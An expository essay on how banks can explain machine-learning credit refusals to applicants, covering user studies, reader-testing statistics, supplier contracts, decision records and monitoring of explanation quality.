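People object to discrimination when an explanation states it openly. In a hiring experiment with about 200 people, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) compared decisions that came with a discriminatory reason, a reason based on experience, or no reason. People judged the decisions with a discriminatory reason the most unfair. They rated systems that gave reasons as more explainable whether or not the reasons were discriminatory, so a high rating for explainability is not evidence of fairness. Real employers would rarely write down a discriminatory reason, because they could be prosecuted for it.

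Discrimination usually works through a proxy, a fact that stands in for a protected characteristic. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped people recognise an unfair model when it used the protected characteristic directly, but had no significant effect when the bias came through a proxy. Recognising the bias did not protect people from it, and with explanations their own decisions became less equal between men and women. At the invented bank, time at an address could be a proxy if some groups have to move more often. The applicant would read "your shorter time at your address" and have no way of telling whether it was a proxy.

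The kind of explanation also affects which faults people can find. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) showed more than 160 online workers four styles of explanation. Some styles were better for exposing a fault in the whole model, and others for exposing unequal treatment in a particular case.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a more recent online experiment on parole, reports an encouraging result: people decided more fairly when they had explanations that dealt with fairness itself. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the explanations, so they knew exactly how biased each recommendation was. A bank doesn't know how biased its own model's recommendations are, so it would first have to compare outcomes between groups, as Krishnan recommends, and could then tell its loan officers what it had found.

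### Lawyers reading a credit refusal

*The explanation dialogues* reports how experts in European data protection law responded to the output of interpretability software. The researchers trained a model on German credit records, had it refuse a loan, and asked the experts to assess the explanations as the bank's in-house legal consultants would. Nine of the roughly 30 people they approached completed the questionnaire, and the researchers held six interviews. Every respondent saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of the single decision: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals from DiCE, and a pair of if-then rules from a program called LORE.

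| Explanation | Could a customer follow it? | Could she use it to contest the refusal? | Could she check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | Mostly no | No | No |
| SHAP, this decision | Divided | Divided | Clearly no |
| DiCE | Mostly no | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | Divided | No or unsure | Divided |

Only nine people responded, and only four of them saw LORE, so the table shows opinions and isn't enough to rank the methods. The respondents' objections are more useful than their verdicts. They wanted plain text instead of charts, and information about the customer's own case instead of the model in general. They also wanted to know how the bank had selected the counterfactuals. Several had trouble with the charts, and the SHAP chart of the whole model may have misled one of them about what moving money between accounts would do.

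One respondent thought the DiCE explanation "great to make a customer happy", because it showed the customer how to improve her chances, but could not see how it would help anyone assess discrimination. The CJEU later suggested that a counterfactual explanation, the kind DiCE produces, might be sufficient. Such an explanation could therefore satisfy both a court and the customer and still hide the customer's best ground for a complaint.

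The experts gave similar answers whether the model had refused a bad risk or wrongly refused a good one. Few saw a conflict between the bank's interests and the customer's, although one saw "conflicts in many dimensions". In the researchers' scenario, the bank explains itself voluntarily and truthfully, which may have made conflict seem less likely than Bordt and colleagues think it is.

### What is known about refused applicants

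In most of these experiments, people judged somebody else's case, and there is much less evidence on people who receive a refusal themselves. According to a survey that *The explanation dialogues* cites, only 21% of methods for producing counterfactuals had been tested with people, although advising applicants is one of their main uses. The most relevant evidence is still the FCA's *Credit where credit is due*, in which more information sometimes made consumers worse at challenging errors. That finding is consistent with the results of Correll and colleagues, but neither shows how a particular bank's letter will affect the people who receive it.

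Two other studies offer designs a bank could borrow. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) tested explanations of credit refusals and described a follow-up with 400 people to test whether explanations let people detect that a simulated lender refuses applicants simply for being women. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) had people play loan applicants over several rounds, with chances to improve their qualifications. After each round, they saw how the model had treated each group. The researchers varied the model's fairness, not the explanations, but a bank could compare letters using the same game, which records what people do as well as what they say.

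### Testing the bank's own letter

The bank can run such a test before it sends any letters. It recruits past applicants, including people it refused, and gives them fictional cases. Half of the applicants, chosen at random, read the new letter, and the rest read a notice with only the decision and a phone number. The new letter includes the longer advice drafted earlier about how the required income falls with each year at the address and what happens if the applicant moves.

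| Outcome | Task | Successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling informed | Rate how well the letter explains the refusal | None; the bank only compares the ratings with the other results |
| Understanding | Compare two letters with two sheets of facts, one of which does not match its letter | Names the wrong fact and accepts the other letter as correct |
| Acting better | Choose the plan that will lead to a loan | Stay, raise income to 40 thousand and apply in two years |
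| Acting better | Say whether to ask for a review in each of the two cases | Asks when the record is wrong |

Only readers of the new letter can do the second task, since the bare notice lists no facts. The task needs a correct letter as well as a faulty one, because a reader who suspects everything would find every planted error.

For the third task, the bank offers two plans besides the right one: the applicant could move to another town for a job that pays 50 thousand, or stay, keep her present income and apply next year. Both would leave her below the bank's threshold, which the right plan just reaches. Readers with the bare notice can only guess, so about a third should choose correctly. If fewer than a third do so with the new letter, the letter is worse than no explanation. A letter that mentioned only the income of 50 thousand could easily have this result, since many readers would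 choose the job.

The bank's draft requirement was that 80 of 100 readers find a planted error. That pass mark is too strict for a good letter. The chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for every j from the pass mark up to n

where n is the number of readers, p is the share of all applicants who would succeed, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j readers out of n. Suppose the bank wants to approve letters that work for 80% of applicants and reject those that work for only 70%.

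| Readers of the letter | Pass mark | Chance that a 70% letter passes | Chance that an 80% letter passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 24% | 63% |
| 100 | 80 | 2% | 56% |
| 100 | 78 | 5% | 74% |
| 200 | 152 | 4% | 93% |
| 300 | 225 | 3% | 99% |

The pass mark has to be below the target because a sample will often fall a little short by chance. With 100 readers and a pass mark of 80, the bank would reject a letter that exactly meets its target almost half the time. With 300 readers, it can set the mark at 225, or 75%, and rarely reject a good letter or accept a poor one.

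A group of 300 is also about the right size for comparing two versions of the letter. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Rates of 70% and 80% give 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 readers per version. Jesus and colleagues chose their sample size similarly, by first deciding how small a difference they wanted to detect.

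The question about choosing between three plans needs a higher pass mark because readers can guess. If 70% know the answer and the others guess, about 80% will choose correctly. If 80% know it, as the bank wants, about 87% will choose correctly. The bank could set the mark at 250 correct answers out of 300, or 83%. A letter that only 70% of readers understand would then pass about 8% of the time.

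A letter can pass overall even if many readers in one group can't use it. Suppose 60 of the 300 readers speak the letter's language as a second language. If 36 of them and 195 of the other 240 find the error, the letter passes with a total of 231, although only 60% of the second-language readers succeeded. Because that group is small, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 71%. The bank should recruit more people from any group it is worried about and set a separate pass mark for that group.

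The organisation also shouldn't keep testing letters until one passes. If five inadequate letters each have a 4% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 18% (1 − 0.96⁵). Drafts should be tried out on a few readers first, and the full test should use new readers and a pass mark written down in advance.

The ratings become useful when compared with the other results. If readers of the new letter feel better informed but choose no better plans than readers of the bare notice, the letter has the fault that Correll and colleagues describe. A third group could read a letter of the same length full of true but useless facts, such as the number of past loans in the database. If they are as satisfied as readers of the new letter, the ratings reflect little more than length. The bank should also be suspicious of a letter that reduces requests for review equally among people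 with correct and incorrect records, because some of the people who no longer ask had a good case.

Loan officers need their own version of the test, built from old loan files whose outcomes the bank knows, including some that the model got wrong. The bank should count how often officers follow the model's mistakes and how often they overrule it when it is right. If it counts only the first, an explanation that makes officers reject the model more often will seem to fix over-reliance, even if they are also rejecting more of its correct decisions.

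Fictional cases can't show what people do when the loan is their own. After the letter passes, the bank could randomly assign two lawful versions to its 5,000 refused applicants a year and track the results. It should count successes per letter sent. Suppose 400 of the 2,500 people who get version A reapply and 100 succeed, while 200 of the 2,500 who get version B reapply and 80 succeed. Version B has a higher success rate among people who reapply, 40% against 25%, and leads to fewer second refusals. But 20 fewer people get a loan, and the bank would have to phone some of those who didn't reapply to find out whether version B had put off applicants who would have qualified.

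## Assigning the work inside the organisation and across suppliers

A letter can pass every test and still not help the applicant, because other people have to act before and after she reads it. Suppose she has lived at her address for six years but the credit bureau's file records two. The letter lists the two years and names the bureau, so she spots the mistake and rings the bank. The employee who answers can see her score of 28 but not the facts behind it, and advises her to write to the bureau. A month later the bureau corrects its file, but nobody at the bank runs the model again, so she never learns that her correct score is 60 and that she qualified all along.

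Nothing was wrong with the letter. The bank had just never given anyone the job of rescoring applicants after a correction. Getting an explanation to an applicant and acting on her reply takes at least five groups of people:

| Who | Their part | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Delivers the score with the facts behind it, and announces changes to the model | Delivers a bare number |
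| The bank's developers | Connect the model, the explanation software and the records | Build charts that only developers can read |
| Compliance staff | Decide what the letter must contain and approve the wording | Approve a template and never hear that the model has changed |
| Front-line staff | Answer questions and open corrections | Cannot see the facts or change them |
| Reviewers | Check the case and overturn wrong refusals | Lack the time or authority to disagree |

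If each of the five groups does its part correctly 97% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, an applicant who needs all five has about an 86% chance (0.97⁵) of having every part done correctly. About 140 in every 1,000 such applicants would be affected by at least one failure, even though each group could report an excellent record.

### Who receives explanations

Interviews with practitioners suggest that explanations often do not reach the people affected by a decision. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed roughly 30 people from about 20 organisations about how they used explanations of single decisions. Feature attributions were the most common kind, and the most common readers were engineers, who mostly used them to debug a model before release. None of the eight selected deployments listed in the paper gave explanations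 to the person the decision was about. Five gave them to engineers, and the other three gave them to loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators.

One company in the study explained credit models for lenders. The lender's data scientists trained a model, and risk analysts looked at its Shapley values to check whether it relied on the facts a person would use. Customer support staff could also use the values, as percentages, to answer questions about a decision. The lenders did not show applicants the values as the reasons for the outcome, although the company hoped they eventually would.

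Those percentages would have been of limited help to the support staff. Compared with the invented bank's typical approved customer, the applicant lost 26 points on her address and 21 on her income, so an employee would see 55% and 45%. He could tell her that her address counted more than her income, but not that four more years there would be enough for approval.

Organisations withheld explanations for several reasons. Some explanations contradicted what experts in the field believed, often because the model had learned a coincidence in the data. Others took too long to compute or might have leaked private information. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past drivers had most influenced their premium, but the calculation was too slow. When the insurer let it finish, many of the drivers it identified were unusual cases that affected everybody's price, rather than people similar to the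 customer. A more basic problem, Bhatt and colleagues found, was that organisations had no procedure for deciding why they wanted an explanation.

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 people from 20 companies and sorted those involved into builders, breakers and consumers. Builders make the model, and breakers, who include auditors, product managers and subject experts, look for faults in it. Consumers use the output, such as bank representatives who handle loan requests and explain the results to customers. An applicant who is refused a loan belongs to none of these groups, and relies for an explanation on the bank representative, who relies on the builders and breakers.

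The interviewees said people asked for explanations most often after a model had gone into use. This is late, because many of the choices that determine whether anyone can explain a model come before it is built. At some companies, especially in heavily regulated industries, builders wrote a "model white paper" with auditors at the start, explaining what each input meant, how the team had constructed it, and why using it did not risk breaking the law. A data engineer at a major bank said working with compliance staff this early made it easier to win their trust later.

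Builders also struggled to judge what their colleagues didn't know, which two of them called the "curse of knowledge". Some apparent faults in the model were actually elsewhere. One interviewee described a data scientist who told a colleague to reuse the previous settings. The team then had to work out whether the problem was in the model or the data system around it. If a bank made only its modelling team responsible for explanations, no one would be responsible for faults of this sort.

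Later interviews mostly confirm this. Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies for their Stuttgart study, *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024). The practitioners often used SHAP and LIME to understand their own models, but typically made tailored explanations for other people. Their recurring complaints included difficulty communicating with non-technical colleagues and the lack of a standard approach. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) reports nearly the same difficulties among 18 practitioners doing varied work with text at one large technology company, partly because departments that had to cooperate did not share standard practices. If teams within one company can't agree on a method, a bank and its supplier are unlikely to use the same one unless they deliberately arrange it.

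The participants in these studies were mainly people who build models. Of Hong's 22 interviewees, 17 described themselves as data scientists or machine learning engineers, and most of the organisations in Bhatt's main group belonged to an association that promotes good practice in AI. None of the studies set out to interview call-centre staff or refused applicants. They are good evidence of what developers do with explanations, but weaker evidence of what happens when explanations reach those staff and applicants.

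### What has changed since 2020

The legal position has changed most, because since the CJEU's 2025 ruling a European lender can no longer answer a refused applicant with a general description. Some lenders, such as Upstart, have also connected interpretability software to their letters to applicants.

In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners who work on language systems and found low satisfaction with current explanation methods. This dissatisfaction matters more now that so many organisations use language systems. None of the later interview studies repeats the 2020 comparison of who receives explanations, so it is unclear whether a larger share of explanations now reaches the people concerned.

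The other big change is who builds the models. Most people in the early interviews could speak to the developer in person, but staff at a bank that buys its scores often can't.

### Systems bought from suppliers

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which covers British regulators' fourth survey of AI in finance, found that third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material, roughly the ones that matter most to them. In the survey, 77% of firms reported deep knowledge of how their in-house systems worked, compared with 24% for bought-in systems. To manage the difference, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

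DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports a sample of 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire. The firms included banks, insurers and investment firms. The third-party share of highly material systems had risen from 35% two years earlier, and the third-party share of all systems had risen from 33% to 39%. The regulators caution that the respondents and the scope differed between surveys, so some of the rise may reflect who took part.

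Firms also rated their own knowledge, and a firm may overestimate how well it knows its own model. Still, the gap between 77% and 24% is too wide to attribute to a small sample. The 53% can't be meaningfully multiplied by the 24%, because the first is a share of systems and the second is a share of firms. The survey doesn't show how many of these systems make decisions about individual people.

It is safer for a bank to understand how a supplier's score works than to rely on the supplier's assurance that it is "explainable". If the assurance is false, the bank may be able to claim damages, but it still has no reasons to put in the letter. Lenders seem aware of this, since 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a constraint on using outside systems.

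### What the contract must secure

The bank should write its letter first and then work out what it needs from the supplier to fill it in. For the invented bank, that gives six terms:

| The supplier provides | What the bank needs it for | How to test it before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Every fact behind each score, with its value, source and date | The list of facts in the letter | Request the facts for ten past applicants |
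| Reasons calculated against the bank's own reference group | The order of reasons | Ask for one applicant's reasons against two different groups |
| Permission to score altered applications in bulk | Checking reasons and finding ways to qualify | Run one month's checks as a trial |
| Notice of every change, and access to old versions | Complaints about past decisions | Reproduce a score from last year |
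| A deadline for correcting facts and rescoring | Applicants with errors in their files | Plant an error in a test file |
| Cooperation with authorities and courts | Disputes over parts the supplier keeps secret | Ask who would respond, and how quickly |

The third term is easy to overlook and can be expensive. The full monthly check of 200 letters needs 10 million scores, which would cost around 100,000 euros at one cent each, and a bank on those terms will quietly stop checking. The simpler test replaces one group of facts at a time. With ten groups, it takes 11 scores per letter and costs about 22 euros a month for all 200 letters. The bank could negotiate a flat fee for the full check, or run the simpler test monthly and the full check on only a few letters. It should also check that a clause against reverse engineering doesn't prohibit these checks.

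The correction term has to specify who deals with the applicant. Under the SCHUFA ruling the supplier may also owe her an explanation, so two companies could be responsible for answering her and neither do it, as in the case of the wrong address. It would be simplest for the bank to take every request, get what it needs from the supplier and reply itself, even where the supplier has its own legal duty.

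A small lender may have little power to insist on these terms, but it could join other lenders in asking for them, perhaps through a trade association. This would also save the supplier from negotiating with each lender separately. The AI Act's duties on suppliers will help from December 2027, but a bank could receive all the information the Act requires and still lack the reasons for a particular refusal. If the supplier won't provide those reasons, the bank should buy a different score or use its own scorecard.

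### Records that outlast the model

An applicant may complain months after her refusal, and by then the model may have changed. At the invented bank, the applicant receives her letter in March, the supplier revises the formula in June so that each year at an address counts for 3 points instead of 5, and she complains in September. An employee who enters her facts into the current model gets a score of 24 (30 + 6 − 12), but her letter was based on a score of 28. The typical approved customer, with an income of 45 thousand and six years at one address, now scores 63. Income accounts for 15 points of the 39-point gap, the address for 12 and the shared deduction for 12. If the deduction is split equally, income accounts for 21 points and the address for 18.

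The letter explaining an applicant's refusal listed her address as the first reason, and this was correct for the model that refused her. If that model has since been replaced, an employee who has only the new one will think the letter was wrong and may send her a second letter that contradicts it.

To avoid this, the bank has to store more than the score:

- the facts the model used, with their sources and dates
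- the version of the model and the threshold in force that day
- the reference group and the settings of the explanation software, including the starting number for any random sampling
- the letter exactly as she received it
- what a reviewer did, and why

The last item matters because a reviewer's reasons exist nowhere else. Data protection law stops the bank from keeping personal data longer than it needs, so somebody has to set a deletion date that leaves time for complaints.

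Model documentation, like the white paper that Hong and colleagues describe, would let a complaints handler look up what "years at address" means, such as whether a move within the same building restarts the count. It can't show what value the model used for one applicant. The interviews establish that some companies write such papers and find them useful for getting a model approved, but they don't establish that customers get better explanations as a result.

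Decision records are easier to test. Each quarter, someone outside the project could pick 50 old letters and try to reproduce each one's score and reasons from the stored record alone. If all 50 attempts succeed, the bank can be about 95% confident that the test would fail for fewer than 6% of its letters.

### Software that holds the parts together

Most explanation software comes as a package that a developer attaches to a model. It leaves the bank to build everything around it, including storage, access rights and a screen for front-line staff. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *X-SYS*, offer a general design for the whole system. It has five components:

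- screens for the people who use explanations
- services that compute the explanations
- services that run the model
- storage for data, past explanations and their versions
- a control layer that routes requests, limits who can see what, and keeps an audit log

The design aims to let staff trace an explanation to the model and data that produced it, get answers quickly, serve many kinds of user, and replace one component without rebuilding the rest. For example, the bank's supplier could change the model without the bank having to redesign its call-centre screen.

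Speed matters on the telephone. If the applicant asks "What if I earned 40 thousand?", an employee with the right screen could enter the figure and tell her that she would score 50 and still fall short. Labarta and colleagues cite research that systems should respond within about a second to avoid interrupting people's thoughts. Their solution is to do the slow calculations in advance and leave only quick ones for the conversation. A bank that only sends letters doesn't need most of this, because letters can wait overnight.

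Labarta and colleagues have so far built one system to the design, for exploring models that work with images. In their example, the word "regular" on a picture of a melanoma led a medical model to misclassify it, and a user corrected the result by suppressing the part of the model that responded to text. This task is very different from explaining a loan refusal. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the design suits other fields or helps the people who build such systems, and they have not measured its four intended qualities under realistic load. A bank's software architects could use the design as a checklist. The logging system that Huynh and colleagues developed with a credit rating agency does less, but it is closer to what the bank needs.

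### Tracking how many decisions a firm can explain

Even a well-built system can get worse without anyone noticing. Customers change, the model meets cases unlike those it learned from, and its explanations may deteriorate while its accuracy holds up. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes that firms measure this every week. Staff take a sample of 500 decisions, rate the explanation of each, and report the share that falls below a minimum. Pathak calls that share the Explainability Debt Score. The rating combines three numbers:

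quality = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Coverage measures how much of the variation in the prediction the eight leading inputs account for. Agreement measures how similarly SHAP and LIME rank the inputs, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. Stability measures how closely explanations of similar decisions match from week to week. In the case study, a decision counted as explained if its quality reached 0.75.

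This rating can fail a decision that is easy to explain. The invented bank's formula has two inputs, so coverage is always 1, and its reasons don't drift, so stability is also 1. But if LIME ranks the two inputs in the opposite order from SHAP, agreement is −1 and quality is 0.4 (0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2). The bank would have to record the decision as unexplained, although anyone can check it by hand. A high rating can also mislead, because two methods can agree on an order that no applicant would understand.

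Pathak spent a year following a fraud detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day. Its accuracy stayed at 98.46% while the share of unexplained decisions rose from 11% to 23%. When auditors then asked why it had denied a particular transaction, the team could not give an explanation that met the required standard. Pathak concludes that the firm could have predicted the failure six months ahead.

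The paper's figures don't support that. The limit was 25%, so the system had not crossed it on the day of the audit. Pathak reports a rise of 0.8 percentage points a week, but going from 11% to 23% in 51 weeks is a rise of about 0.24 points a week. Starting from 17% in week 26, the system would have reached the limit in week 36 at the reported rate and in about week 59 at the actual rate. The paper's forecast was week 50.

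Another main finding is impossible as stated. Pathak attributes 78% of the unexplained decisions to transactions above 10,000 dollars, which made up 12% of the volume. But 78% of the reported 23% of decisions that were unexplained is 18% of all decisions, which is more than that 12%. The weekly samples included a disproportionate number of large transactions by design, which may have caused the discrepancy. If so, 23% isn't the unexplained share of all the firm's decisions either.

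TRACE also includes a daily alarm for the most sensitive decisions, which goes off unless all 100 decisions in a sample pass. A system that could explain 99% of its decisions would set it off on about 63% of days (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and staff would soon learn to ignore it. The evidence comes from one system and one author, who has applied for a patent on parts of the method. Pathak dates the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to August 2026, but for stand-alone systems they start in December 2027. The Act's entry on credit scoring also exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

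The underlying idea is still good. A firm that monitors only accuracy can miss a decline in its explanations, and an average over all decisions can hide a bad result in the category that matters most. The bank could more simply measure the share of last month's refusals for which staff can reproduce the score and reasons from the record, every suggested change actually leads to approval, and the letter went out on time. Unlike Pathak's score, this measure would fall if the bank produced excellent reasons but didn't send them. The bank should report it separately for each loan product and each supplier.

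### When a policy exists and nobody follows it

DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire in the 2026 survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews and tests for data leakage. The survey asked about AI in general, but there is probably a similar gap between policy and checking for explanations. One researcher interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues felt that senior managers had strongly promoted explainability, and at some organisations it had become a "checkbox".

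Herrmann (2026) argues in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that employees follow management's rules only as far as the rules become part of everyday work, and that the habits that last are those that help people coordinate. His cases come from industrial maintenance, so they are not evidence about lending, but the argument easily applies there too. If opening a correction takes 20 minutes and the call centre allows six minutes a call, employees will tell the applicant to write to the bureau, regardless of the policy.

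Each group in the chain also has its own goals, which it can meet in good faith without giving the applicant a useful explanation. Managers may judge developers by accuracy and release dates, and the call centre by how few calls it gets. Compliance staff need a document to show the regulator, and the supplier wants to protect its formula.

The bank gains from good explanations, since a wrongly refused applicant is a lost customer, but the gain is probably small. If 1% of its 5,000 refusals a year come from errors that a clear letter would reveal, and each recovered loan earns 500 euros, the bank makes 25,000 euros, which wouldn't pay for one employee. Fear of a fine is a stronger motive, but it encourages the bank to focus on whatever an inspector is likely to look at, and a policy document is much easier to inspect than a telephone call.

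A firm can name people as accountable and still leave it unclear who should deal with a problem. In the regulators' 2024 survey, 84% of firms had a person or team accountable for their AI framework, according to Tech Monitor. Executives were accountable at 72% of firms, and developers and data teams at 64%. If both figures cover the same firms, at least 36% had named both groups, which makes it easy for each to assume the other is dealing with a problem.

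For refusals, the bank would do better to put one manager in charge of everything from the supplier's data to the corrected decision. The manager needs a budget for checks and reader tests, and the authority to stop automatic refusals when the letters are wrong. Her targets should include how many errors the bank corrects and how long the corrections take, because a target of fewer complaints would reward her for making it harder to complain.

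A bank could check whether staff follow the policy by running a test case through the whole process. A colleague plays a refused applicant whose file contains a planted error, reads the letter, calls the regular customer number and asks for a correction. The test succeeds only if the bank corrects the record, runs the model again and sends a new decision.
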